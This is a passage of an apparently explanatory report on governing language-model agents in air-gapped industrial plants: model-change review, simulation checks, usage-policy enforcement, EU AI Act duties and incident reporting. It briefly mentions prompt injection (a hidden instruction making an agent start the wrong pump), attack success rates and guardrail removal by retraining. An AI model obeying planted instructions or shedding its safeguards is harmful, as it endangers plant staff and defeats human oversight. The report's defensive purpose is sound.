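- who has to authorise it

The employer must tell affected staff about the change and train them before the process starts up again. If the change alters the plant's recorded safety information, the employer must also carry out a pre-startup review. Before dangerous chemicals enter the process, this review must confirm that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate and staff have finished their training.

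The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. If a feed pump fails, the plant can fit another with the specified flow, pressure and materials without a review, but fitting a larger pump requires one.

A plant should treat a new model as a change, even if the vendor presents it as a replacement in kind because it has the same size and works with the same software. A replacement in kind has to meet the specification for the item it replaces, and no specification states how a language model should answer every question.

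The US rule doesn't mention AI, and it may not apply to an assistant that only searches manuals. A sensible test for any plant is whether an alteration could affect what the agent does to the process or what staff do on its advice. That test would classify the common alterations as follows.

| Alteration | Treat as a change? | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including a retrained or compressed version of the same model | Yes | All tests, then a trial alongside the old model |
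| Edited prompt | Yes | All automatic tests, plus a reading by a second engineer |
| New tool or wider permissions | Yes | A new hazard analysis and tests of the limits |
| New control logic or operating procedure | Yes, as part of the plant change that produced it | Questions with known answers about the altered equipment |
| Routine documents, such as shift logs | No, if they come in through an approved procedure | Their source, and a search for hidden text |
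| An identical server | No | The fingerprints of the software and weights, and a short test |

Prompt edits are the easiest changes to overlook because anyone with access can make one in a minute. An instruction to keep answers short might make the agent leave out the warning that a valve reading is an hour old.

Staffing decisions can also count as changes. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA management of change matter if I don't run a refinery* cites a 2009 memorandum from OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, on when personnel changes need management-of-change review. If a plant cuts a controls engineer's job because the agent now writes the code, it may have to review that decision.

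### New models on an isolated site

Correcting an ordinary program affects the edited lines and whatever depends on them, but training a language model adjusts numbers that contribute to many different answers. A version that fixes an error in pressure units may therefore also interpret maintenance notes differently or call tools in another order.

Results from Chen and colleagues show that a model's overall score can be misleading. When models wrote code directly, GLM-5.2 passed 80% of tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 78%. Inside an adapted version of AutoPLC, a workflow that looks up examples and repairs code, GLM-5.2 passed only 51% and Haiku 4.5 passed 80%. A plant that used this workflow but picked its next model by the direct score would have ended up with a much worse system.

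A switch can also improve performance on one kind of task and worsen it on another. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, replacing GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.8 Flash would have raised the success rate on easy movement tasks from 73% to 96%, but lowered it on hard ones from 16% to 5%. Both comparisons involve models from different companies. Two versions of one model would probably differ less, but a plant can't tell how much less without testing.

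An isolated plant can choose when to switch to a new model, and its staff already know many of the old model's faults. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to update and validate models regularly. They recommend starting on test equipment, then moving to realistic non-production systems with real hardware, and testing in production last.

If a plant has 300 test cases and an engineer needs five minutes to judge each, one round takes 25 hours, which is manageable once a year. Testing monthly updates would take 300 hours a year, or about two months of one engineer's work. Even then, 300 cases would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

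A yearly update during a planned shutdown seems a reasonable starting point for an agent that controls equipment, with earlier updates only for faults that affect the site. An assistant that only gives advice could change more often. In either case, the plant can run the old and new models on the same questions for a few weeks while staff see only the old model's answers. It should keep the old weights in case the new model does worse, and add every mistake the agent has made on site to the test cases.

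### Testing changes in simulation first

Some agents propose changes too often for an engineer to review each one. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a simulation to check the changes. Language-model agents choose and tune a controller for a roll-to-roll machine, which unwinds a long strip of material, runs it over rollers and winds it up again. The strip can wrinkle or tear if its tension varies.

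Before the software applies new settings, it runs them in a simulation. The settings must keep the motor commands within limits, perform better than the current settings, and still hold the tension when the simulated machine's properties vary. If they pass, the software applies them without waiting for a person to approve them. If they fail, the model tries again.

Li and colleagues deliberately made the checking simulation inaccurate, with a third less friction than the machine and rollers 14% larger. The controller the agents picked had a typical tension error of 0.38 newtons in that simulation but 2.36 on the machine. After two rounds of adjustment, the error fell to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a standard control method. In a second test, where the strip sped up tenfold, three rounds cut the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons.

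The agents therefore coped well with wrong numbers in the simulation. But the "real" machine in these tests was also a simulation, although the abstract calls it a lab-scale system, and tests on hardware are still to come. Both simulations used the same equations, which assume that the strip never slips on the rollers and leave out rollers without motors. If a real strip slipped, the check could approve settings that make it worse. This evidence does not support the claim in one caption that the check ensures "zero unsafe deployments". The strip also moved slowly, and Li and colleagues expect control to be harder at production speeds.

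Every simulator leaves something out. Kim and colleagues' simulator models how long a gripper takes to close but not how hard it presses, so a program that crushed the workpiece could pass. A plant can reduce this risk by comparing the simulator's predictions with the records in its data historian, especially after maintenance. It can also apply approved changes in small steps and automatically return to the old settings if measurements leave the predicted range.

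### Running without the agent

CISA and ASD's ACSC want plants to have a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control, and to include the AI's possible failures and ways to bypass it in their safety and emergency procedures. If an agent that sets the reactor's feed stops responding after raising it to 55%, the gateway could leave the feed there or return it to 40%. Engineers should choose in advance, because a jump back may disturb the process more than the higher feed does. An agent can also keep running while giving wrong commands, so control-room staff need a bypass switch they can use without asking the vendor.

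The fallback also depends on people who can still do the work without the agent. If engineers let the agent trace the cause of every turbine trip, they will get slower at doing it themselves, and new engineers may never learn how.

The US rule requires refresher training on operating procedures at least every three years, which is much too rare for a skill the agent has taken over. A plant could switch the agent off for one shift a month, at a quiet time, and have engineers trace the cause of an old trip by hand. If the task takes two hours in the first year and six in the third, the plant needs more practice sessions or a fallback plan that allows for six hours.

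## Usage policies the provider cannot enforce

Approval steps, tests and practice shifts are rules that a plant makes for itself. Its agent also comes with rules from outside, because providers and industrial vendors restrict what people may do with their models. People use "usage policy" for four different things:

- A licence term is a condition on the provider's permission to use the model. It applies to anyone who downloads the weights.
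- A contract clause binds companies that have signed an agreement with each other, such as a vendor and an operator.
- A technical restriction blocks an action, like the gateway that accepts only fan speeds between 40% and 60%.
- A site rule is the operator's own instruction to its staff.

| Kind of rule | Who can detect a breach | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Licence term | The provider, if someone reports the breach or it becomes public | The provider can end the permission and sue, but the weights stay on the plant's server |
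| Contract clause | The other company, from visits, records or support requests | It can stop updates and support, end the contract or claim damages |
| Technical restriction | Software at the plant, when it blocks the action | The action fails, and staff can look into the attempt |
| Site rule | Supervisors, colleagues and anyone who reads the plant's logs | The operator can withdraw someone's access, discipline them or switch off the agent |

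### What current policies allow in a plant

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* rules out a large part of ordinary plant use. It bans using the model for activities that risk death or injury, including those in nuclear industries and the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Meta used the same wording about machinery for Llama 3, and Xia fine-tuned a small model from that family for a laboratory production line. A factory that repeated the experiment on a large press would probably breach the policy.

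The policy is less clear about an assistant that only explains turbine trips. It covers any use "related to" the operation of critical infrastructure, which could include explaining why a power station shut down. But the heading above the examples refers to activities that could kill or injure someone, and reading an old alarm list is unlikely to do either. An operator could ask Meta, which invites requests from people whose use is prohibited. The question matters legally because Meta makes compliance with the policy a condition of the Llama 3.2 licence.

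Companies based in the EU also get no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, unless they are end users of someone else's product. A German chemical company therefore couldn't download one, but it could buy a vendor's product that contains one. The vendor would still have agreed not to let others use the model to operate heavy machinery.

Meta's newer open model, Muse Glimmer, has a more permissive licence. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for agents that run locally, released on 10 August under Apache 2.0. This standard open-source licence doesn't restrict how people use the software. But Baseten's *Meta AI* also mentions a usage policy, which an operator should read before installing the model. A model with a permissive licence can still be unsuitable. In one test of attacks on agents, 28.4%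 of those on Muse Glimmer succeeded.

NVIDIA has reduced its conditions too. Its *Open Model License Agreement* (2025), last modified on 24 October 2025, doesn't mention infrastructure or machinery. It refers users to *Trustworthy AI* (2024), which prohibits only unlawful uses. But anyone who weakens a safety guardrail in the model automatically loses the licence unless they add a similar one that suits their use. If a chemical works retrained a model to stop refusing questions about toxic gases, it would need a replacement guardrail to keep the licence, perhaps a filter that blocks questions about releasing the gases. NVIDIA could not tell from outside the plant whether the filter existed.

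Under the same licence, NVIDIA can change the terms to comply with the law, and users must then accept the new version or stop using the model. Staff at an isolated plant would have to use a computer elsewhere to check for changes. The *Open Model Agreement* of 2 April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026) dropped the guardrail condition and made the permission irrevocable, except for users who sue over patents or copyright in the model. Because the terms vary by release, operators should keep a dated copy of the licence with the weights.

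Paid software comes with more conditions. In its *Software License Agreement* of May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) says it has not tested or certified the software for any "Critical Application" and that customers are solely responsible for building in enough safety features and backup. Customers also need NVIDIA's permission to give third parties performance data about the software. A plant that wants to compare its agent's error rates with another plant's should probably get that permission in writing first.

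The policies for OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted models seldom apply in an air-gapped plant. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in critical infrastructure without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibited using its models to attack critical infrastructure, but not to run it. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 and, in a short accompanying policy, asks users to obey the law. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so a plant could run Claude on its own server only by special agreement.

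| Terms | Assistant that explains turbine trips | Agent that moves valves at a power station |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 | Unclear | Forbidden |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 licence | Allowed | Allowed, with the model's guardrails or similar ones |
| NVIDIA, April 2026 licence | Allowed | Allowed |
| OpenAI, hosted models, October 2025 | Allowed | High-stakes decisions need human review |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Allowed | Allowed |
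| Anthropic, September 2025 | Allowed | Not ruled out by the infrastructure clause |

A provider can also set conditions on using its models in plants instead of banning that use. In its *Acceptable use policy*, Writer, which sells language models to businesses, classes managing critical infrastructure as a high-risk use and requires customers to follow additional rules for it.

### Is a rule empty if nobody outside can check it?

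The case against relying on such terms in an isolated plant has three premises:

1. Companies follow an inconvenient rule only if they expect a penalty for breaking it.
2. A penalty follows only if someone outside the company finds out about the breach.
3. Nobody outside an air-gapped plant can find out what its agent does.

If all three hold, an operator can accept any policy and ignore it.

Customers sometimes take unenforceable terms seriously. Anthropic couldn't see how the Defense Department used Claude, so the department could have accepted the two disputed restrictions and ignored them. Instead it fought to have them removed. This may be partly because the model was trained to refuse some requests, but large organisations also have lawyers who read terms before anyone signs. A vendor that wants to sell to power stations can easily comply with Meta's ban by building on a different model.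 But at a small factory where an engineer downloaded Llama, perhaps nobody has read the policy.

Outsiders can also learn of a breach later. A former employee or a competitor could report it to the email address Meta provides for reporting misuse. This is weak enforcement, but hosted services may not be much stricter. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published what they allow and forbid, but only three disclosed how they enforced these rules.

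An accident would probably reveal a breach, because investigators and lawyers would ask for the agent's records. Both of NVIDIA's open licences require users to cover third-party claims against NVIDIA arising from their use of the model, so if an injured worker sued NVIDIA, the company that had accepted the licence would have to pay. Vendors also have reason to care, because revised EU product-liability rules cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

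The threat of liability works poorly against rare accidents, though. Even if an agent's errors raised the reactor's accident rate to one in 114 years, the plant would still have a 92% chance of going ten years without an accident. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years might well take that risk.

Audits could reveal a breach of the usage policy before anyone gets hurt, but the provider needs a contract that gives it the right to carry them out. Neither of NVIDIA's open licences gives the company a right to inspect anything. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend regular security audits of AI systems, or proof that the vendor has carried them out. A security audit could find a weak password without showing whether the plant follows the usage policy, so the contract should state what the auditor may check.

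An industrial vendor is better placed than the provider to enforce usage policies because it can visit its customers and withhold services from them. NVIDIA relies on this in its paid agreement, which requires a vendor that builds a product on the software to bind its own customers to terms at least as protective. If either company has reason to think that one of those customers is breaking the terms, the two must investigate together. NVIDIA can end the agreement over a serious breach, usually after giving the customer 30 days to correct it. The customer must then destroy every copy and confirm this in writing if asked. The confirmation is weak evidence, but a manager may hesitate to sign a false one.

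This is a standard agreement for many kinds of business, so it doesn't show how often such investigations happen or whether any have involved a plant. Vendors also dislike accusing their customers. Still, a plant that depends on a vendor for spare parts and updates has much more to lose than one that downloaded a file. Vendors should have duties to their customers too, and CISA and ASD's ACSC want AI vendors to disclose any sign that their product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

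An insurer could make cover depend on a specific condition, such as keeping the agent off the safety controllers, and have an engineer check compliance before renewal, without needing a live connection. But the insurer would enforce its own conditions, not the provider's policy, and would struggle to set a fair price without failure data from isolated plants.

Certification has a similar limit, because a certificate covers the version the assessor tested, and a plant can change the prompt the next day. CISA and ASD's ACSC also note that international AI standards mostly suit office IT. In the EU, assessment bodies can apply for approval in a category that includes agentic AI. But companies selling high-risk AI for critical infrastructure normally assess it themselves, since among the uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) provides for outside assessment only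 of biometric systems.

The argument therefore holds mainly for licence terms on downloaded weights. It is much weaker for a vendor's service contract, and it does not cover public authorities, which can inspect a site without a contract.

### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever develops it and sells it, or puts it into service, under their own name. For a plant's agent, this is usually the industrial vendor. The company using the system, usually the plant's operator, is the "deployer". The company that trained the model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, so "system provider" is a clearer name for the vendor's role.

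Most duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that need an outside assessment, such as pressure equipment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain these categories but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

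In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system used only for assistance, convenience or better performance, for purposes unrelated to safety, no longer counts as one. But it does count if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, whatever the vendor designed it for.

An agent that a water company uses to save money on chlorine would probably be high-risk, because although its purpose is efficiency, a wrong dose could make a town ill. GE Vernova's assistant probably still isn't high-risk, although the case would be less clear if engineers relied on it when deciding whether to restart a turbine. An agent that feeds a chemical reactor could cause a fatal explosion, but it would be high-risk only through product law, because chemical works are not on the list of critical infrastructure.

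The Machinery Regulation has become the main set of technical rules for AI with a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must add requirements based on the AI Act to it, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The article on deployers' duties is not among the AI Act articles that the European Union requires the Commission to reflect. A factory that runs an AI-controlled press may therefore have fewer duties under these rules than a water company.

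A deployer can become the system provider by changing what it bought. These are the main cases for the water company's dosing agent:

| What the water company does | Who is the system provider |
|---|---|
| Uses a vendor's dosing agent as sold | The vendor |
| Builds its own dosing agent from downloaded weights | The water company |
| Gives a vendor's read-only assistant control of the dosing pumps | The water company |
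| Retrains a vendor's dosing agent | The water company, if the vendor's assessment didn't foresee the change and it affects compliance; otherwise the vendor |

When the water company gives the read-only assistant control of the pumps, the vendor must normally help it meet its new duties, including by supplying technical documents, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. The vendor does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in a usage policy can therefore leave the water company to meet all the duties without a right to the vendor's help, even if the vendor never checks how anyone uses the product.

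A system provider also needs a written agreement with its model's supplier that sets out the information and technical access the provider will get. The Act exempts free open-source tools from this requirement, but not general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the rule would work for weights that a vendor downloaded, especially when NVIDIA, for example, offers its open models "as is". The 2026 amendments allow fines for breaking either of these duties to cooperate.

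Fine-tuning can also make a company the legal provider of a new general-purpose model, but hardly any plant will reach the threshold. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set it at one third of the computing used to train the original model. If the provider trained its model on 15 trillion tokens and a plant fine-tuned all the model's weights on 100 million tokens of maintenance records, the plant would use about 1/150,000 of the original computing. It would need 5 trillion tokens to reach one third.

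A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and put trained people with enough authority in charge of oversight. It must also monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous, keep the logs, and tell workers and their representatives before introducing it at work. All companies using AI, including those with low-risk assistants, must take steps to improve their staff's understanding of it.

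The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells one unit before the deadline can also keep selling the same design. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include those at some municipal water companies, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

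This exemption gives operators of isolated plants a reason not to update their models. Replacing the weights might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties at once, so an operator might keep a model with known faults to avoid the paperwork.

### A site rule for one maintenance agent

The operator can write and enforce its own rule without waiting for outsiders. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend defining roles clearly, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. The following rule is for a hypothetical gas power station, where an agent on its own server helps maintain two turbines. It covers the kind of low-risk work that governments suggest starting with.

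> This site rule covers the turbine maintenance agent. The maintenance manager owns the rule and will review it in six months, or earlier if the model or its licence changes. The agent may search the turbines' manuals, maintenance records and control logic, and read copies of alarms and measurements. It may explain a trip or alarm, showing the records it used, and draft a work order for a technician to check and submit. It may not send a command or set point to any equipment, change control logic, alarm limits or safety settings, submit or close a work order, or decide whether a turbine is safe to restart. Staff may not give the agent a password, connect their own devices to its server, or load code from it into a controller outside the normal change procedure. They also may not restart a turbine because of the agent's explanation without checking a reading from another source. The controls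 engineer proposes changes to the agent, its permissions or this rule, and the maintenance manager and the OT security lead must both sign them. The vendor may install a change but not approve it. Any shift leader may switch the agent off at any time without asking. Staff must report suspected breaches to the shift leader, who keeps the logs and switches the agent off if the breach could affect equipment. Nobody faces discipline for promptly reporting their own honest mistake.

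The plant also needs a way to detect each kind of breach. This table could go on the back of the page:

| Breach | What blocks it | How staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to command equipment | No network route leads from its server to the controllers | The firewall raises an alarm |
| The agent tries to submit a work order | Its account can only save drafts | The maintenance system logs the refused attempt under the agent's own name |
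| Someone changes the prompt or model without approval | Only two administrators can open those files | Software compares the files' fingerprints with the approved list each morning |
| Someone restarts a turbine without a second reading | Nothing | The manager compares five restart forms a month with the historian |

The ban on restarting without a second reading is the hardest to enforce, because no software can detect why an engineer pressed the restart button. Engineers can also evade the ban on asking the agent for a restart decision by asking whether it sees any reason to wait. A monitor could flag such questions, and the manager could discuss them with the engineers before the habit spreads.

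## Incidents: what counts as one and who has to be told

A shift leader who hears that something has gone wrong with an agent has to work out what kind of event it was, because that determines who else must be told. Safety engineers, security teams and AI developers each mean something different by "incident".

### Five kinds of event

- An accident is an unplanned event that harms people, property or the environment.
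- A near miss is an unplanned event that could have caused such harm but didn't.
- A cyber incident compromises data or computer systems. Some laws cover only unauthorised acts, and others also cover breakdowns with no attacker.
- A model failure is an output or action that was wrong given the information the model had.
- A serious incident, under the EU AI Act, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

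The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in this last definition vague or undefined, which companies have criticised.

One event can belong to several of these categories, or to just one:

| Event | Accident | Near miss | Cyber incident | Model failure | Serious harm under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant mislabels a signal, and an engineer notices | No | No | No | Yes | No |
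| An agent misreads a gauge and overfeeds a reactor, and the SIS stops it | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A pressure sensor sticks, the agent adds feed, and the vessel bursts | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| A hidden instruction makes an agent start the wrong pump, without damage | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An intruder copies the agent's document store | No | No | Yes | No | No |

In the stuck-sensor case, the model's output was sensible given the false reading it received. A second sensor might prevent another burst, but replacing the model wouldn't. CISA and ASD's ACSC make a related distinction by asking operators to plan separately for attacks on an AI system and for failures of the system itself.

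The last column of the table covers only the outcome. The AI Act requires a report only if the system is also high-risk.

The European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft counts harm that occurs through a human decision, such as a doctor choosing the wrong treatment after an AI system misreads a scan. Damage to property is serious if the asset can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption can be "irreversible" even if someone will eventually repair it, for example when specialised equipment has to be rebuilt. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026.

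### Reporting duties and deadlines

The table gives the main duties that could apply to an agent in a plant, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Regime | What triggers it | Deadline | Who tells whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to a serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | System provider tells the national market surveillance authority | Applies from 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start later |
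| EU AI Act, deployer's duty | The operator identifies a serious incident | Immediately, which the draft guidance takes as 24 hours | Operator tells the system provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving a model with "systemic risk" | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Model provider tells the EU's AI Office | Duty since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
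| EU NIS2 Directive | A significant incident affecting a covered company's network and information systems | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month after that | Operator tells the national cybersecurity response team or authority | Through national laws, due by October 2024 |
| EU Seveso III Directive | A major fire, explosion or release involving dangerous substances | As soon as practicable | Operator tells the national authority, which reports the worst cases to the Commission within a year | Since June 2015 |
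| US CIRCIA | A qualifying cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom | Operator tells CISA | Final rule still under White House review on 10 November 2026 |
| US Chemical Safety Board rule | An accidental release that causes death, serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage | 8 hours | Operator tells the board | Adopted in 2020 |
| US process-safety rule | An event that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic chemical release | Investigation starts within 48 hours | The report stays with the employer, who reviews it with affected staff | Since 1992 |
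| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a frontier model that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Frontier developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services; an imminent danger goes to a suitable authority, such as the police | Since 1 January 2026 |

The reporting duty in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change that date. But the omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so on a plain reading, vendors have nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027 at the earliest. The exemption for systems already in use could keep a water company's agent outside the duty for years longer.

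Article 73 doesn't apply directly to AI in machinery, but the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, some of them based on that article.

A vendor can meet the deadlines only if it learns about the event, and at an isolated site it relies on the operator to tell it. Article 73 sets the limit at 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. Freshfields counts from the provider's awareness. If a plant took two weeks to call its vendor, the vendor would have one day left if the count began when the plant became aware, but 15 on Freshfields' reading. Under the draft guidance, an operator that can't reach the vendor within 24 hours takes on the vendor's reporting duties. An operator that built its own high-risk agent has those duties from the start.

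In the United States, CIRCIA would be the main cyber reporting law for privately run plants. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule and sent it to the White House a year later. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although other regulators have their own reporting rules. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may have to report one cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with a different definition and deadline.

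### A wrecked compressor

In a hypothetical case, a chemical company runs the same offline assistant at one site in the EU and one in the United States. The assistant reads alarms and maintenance records but can't control anything. A vendor built it on an open model similar to the one Fu and Gabriel tested.

At 03:10 a compressor that moves flammable gas shuts itself down because of high vibration. Its oil pump is failing, and one bearing is already damaged. The oil system raised an alarm before the shutdown, but its clock runs 40 seconds fast, so the alarm seems to come afterwards. An alarm at that point would look normal, because the compressor's own shaft drives the pump and oil pressure drops whenever the machine stops. The assistant also finds a note that a technician replaced a vibration sensor three weeks earlier. It tells the engineer that the new sensor is probably faulty.

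The engineer agrees and restarts the compressor at 03:50. The bearing collapses and wrecks the machine, at a cost of €3 million. No gas escapes, nobody is hurt and no attacker is involved.

This was an accident because it destroyed property, and also a near miss because it could have caused a fire. Whether it was a model failure is debatable. The wrong clock made the answer plausible, but a careful assistant would have mentioned the oil alarm and suggested checking a second vibration sensor.

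Under the draft EU guidance, the damage is serious and the assistant could be an indirect cause. But chemical works are not on the AI Act's list of critical infrastructure, and an assistant that only explains alarms probably isn't high-risk, so neither the vendor nor the operator would have to report under the Act. Seveso III doesn't require a report either, because there was no major fire, explosion or release.

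NIS2 covers many chemical companies. It defines an incident as an event that compromises data or the services of network and information systems, whether or not an attacker caused it. A wrong answer from a working system probably doesn't qualify, although the faulty clock makes this less certain. A cautious operator would ask its national authority.

In the United States, the law behind CIRCIA defines an incident as something that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority", but the company's own assistant was authorised to read the alarms. The Chemical Safety Board rule applies only if there is a release into the air. The process-safety rule probably does apply, because a compressor full of flammable gas could have broken open. Under that rule, the company would have to start an investigation within 48 hours and keep the report for five years, but not send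 it to anyone.

The model's provider has no duty under California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or under the EU rules for models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵. The model that Fu and Gabriel tested uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight per token, so if the provider trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the total would be:

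6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

This is less than a tenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's.

So the company probably doesn't have to tell any public authority in either country. It would tell its insurer to claim for the compressor, and the manufacturer to order a new one. It might tell the assistant's vendor if the contract required it or if the engineer complained. The vendor downloaded the model from a public website and may have no contact at the provider. The provider would hear of the accident only if the company recognised the assistant's part in it and told the vendor, and the vendor traced the fault to the model and told the provider. Even if each of these four steps happened half the time, the provider would hear of only one such case in 16.

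Small changes to the story would bring in the authorities, although the assistant's answer would be the same each time:

| Change | Who must hear |
|---|---|
| Gas escapes and burns | The Seveso authority if the fire is major; the Chemical Safety Board within 8 hours |
| The restart puts a technician in hospital | The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, within 24 hours |
| A contractor hid the wrong diagnosis in a maintenance note | The NIS2 authority, with a warning in 24 hours, if the disruption is severe; CISA in 72 hours once CIRCIA applies, if the incident qualifies |
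| The compressor is at a power station in 2028 and the assistant counts as a safety component | The vendor within 24 hours; the AI Act authority within 15 days |

The power-station accident might not have to be reported under either the AI Act or NIS2. For listed uses, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers subject to equivalent reporting duties under another EU law to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Freshfields gives NIS2 as one such law. If authorities apply this exception broadly, the AI Act would leave the accident to NIS2, which might not treat a wrong answer as an incident.

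These reporting duties mostly depend on the harm a mistake caused. That makes sense for emergency services and safety inspectors, who need to know about fires and injuries. It works poorly for finding faults in models, because the same wrong answer could be harmless at most plants and fatal at another.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

An investigator of the compressor accident would first need the exact text the model received. The engineer may remember asking "why did it trip?", but the software also added alarms, maintenance notes and instructions. If the plant kept only the answer, the investigator would have to reconstruct the input from records that have since changed. A technician may have corrected the clock that morning, and someone may have amended the note about the sensor. Given the corrected records, the model might answer correctly, and the investigator could wrongly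 conclude that the engineer had misread the original answer.

Article 73 requires providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect the investigation. The draft guidance gives replacing components, overwriting data and changing logs as examples. No such rule would protect the evidence in the compressor case, because the assistant isn't high-risk. Staff can protect that evidence themselves by switching the assistant off and copying its disk before anyone repairs anything.

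Rerunning the original prompt may give a different answer. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that developers usually build some randomness into language models. If a model gives a certain wrong answer in 1 of every 20 runs on average, a single repeat would miss the error 95% of the time, and an investigator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Repeated runs can also help separate possible causes. If the assistant blames the sensor in 14 of 20 runs of the compressor prompt, but in none of 20 runs after the investigator corrects the clock, that would be good evidence that the wrong clock misled the model. The plant could do the whole test offline.

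A correct list of possible causes can also mislead people. Fu and Gabriel distinguish between tracing the conditions that could produce an alarm and finding out which one occurred, which requires measurements. In their published example, the assistant traces the bleed-valve alarm back to 34 signals at the edge of the control logic. If an assistant correctly lists many possible causes but puts the wrong one first, it is unclear whether the model made a mistake or the engineer stopped reading too soon.

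The engineer's decision is the hardest part to assess. The engineer considered the assistant's advice and approved it before the restart. To show that the advice caused the accident, an investigator would have to show that the engineer would otherwise have waited. The engineer may not know, and has a reason to blame the assistant, while the vendor has a reason to blame the engineer, especially if the user manual tells staff to check every answer. The plant would have better evidence if the engineer had written down a diagnosis before reading the assistant's.

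Article 73 requires a report when there is a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, and it allows the first report to be incomplete. Investigators can therefore share what they know before they settle who was to blame. The same standard would be sensible for voluntary reports.

### The minimum record for another site

Another plant using the same assistant doesn't need to know where the compressor was or what gas it moved. It needs enough information to tell whether the same thing could happen there:

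- the model, its version and any retraining
- the question and the kinds of records the model received, including any that were wrong or missing
- the answer, and what turned out to be true
- what other evidence was available, and whether anyone checked it
- what staff did, how long they had, and what happened
- how often the error recurred in repeat tests

For the compressor, the whole record could fit in one paragraph:

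> Version 4.2 of the vendor's assistant, which ran a 35-billion-parameter open model with no retraining on site, was used to explain why a compressor had tripped on high vibration. Its input included alarms from two systems whose clocks differed by 40 seconds, and a note about a recent sensor replacement. It attributed the trip to the new sensor, but the cause was a failing oil pump. A second sensor also showed high vibration, but nobody checked it. One engineer approved a restart after 40 minutes, and the compressor was destroyed. There was no injury or release. The assistant repeated the error in 14 of 20 further runs, and in none of 20 after staff corrected the clock.

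The paragraph contains no control logic, process settings or names. A competitor would learn almost nothing from it, but another plant could use it to check its clocks the same day. Someone who already knew about the accident could still recognise the plant. Leaving out the date makes this less likely, as does waiting to release several plants' reports together.

### Notices from vendors

Industrial vendors already warn customers about security flaws in their products, often with a public reference number that identifies the flaw. No equivalent numbering system exists for a model that confuses the order of alarms. A vendor could number its own notices and send them to every plant with the affected version, by post if necessary.

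A useful notice would describe the conditions in which the error appears and what to do until a fix arrives. It could also include a test. For the compressor fault, the vendor could invent an alarm list with the same clock error and ask each plant to run it through its assistant 20 times. This would suit isolated sites well, because the plant would learn whether its assistant has the problem without sending any data out.

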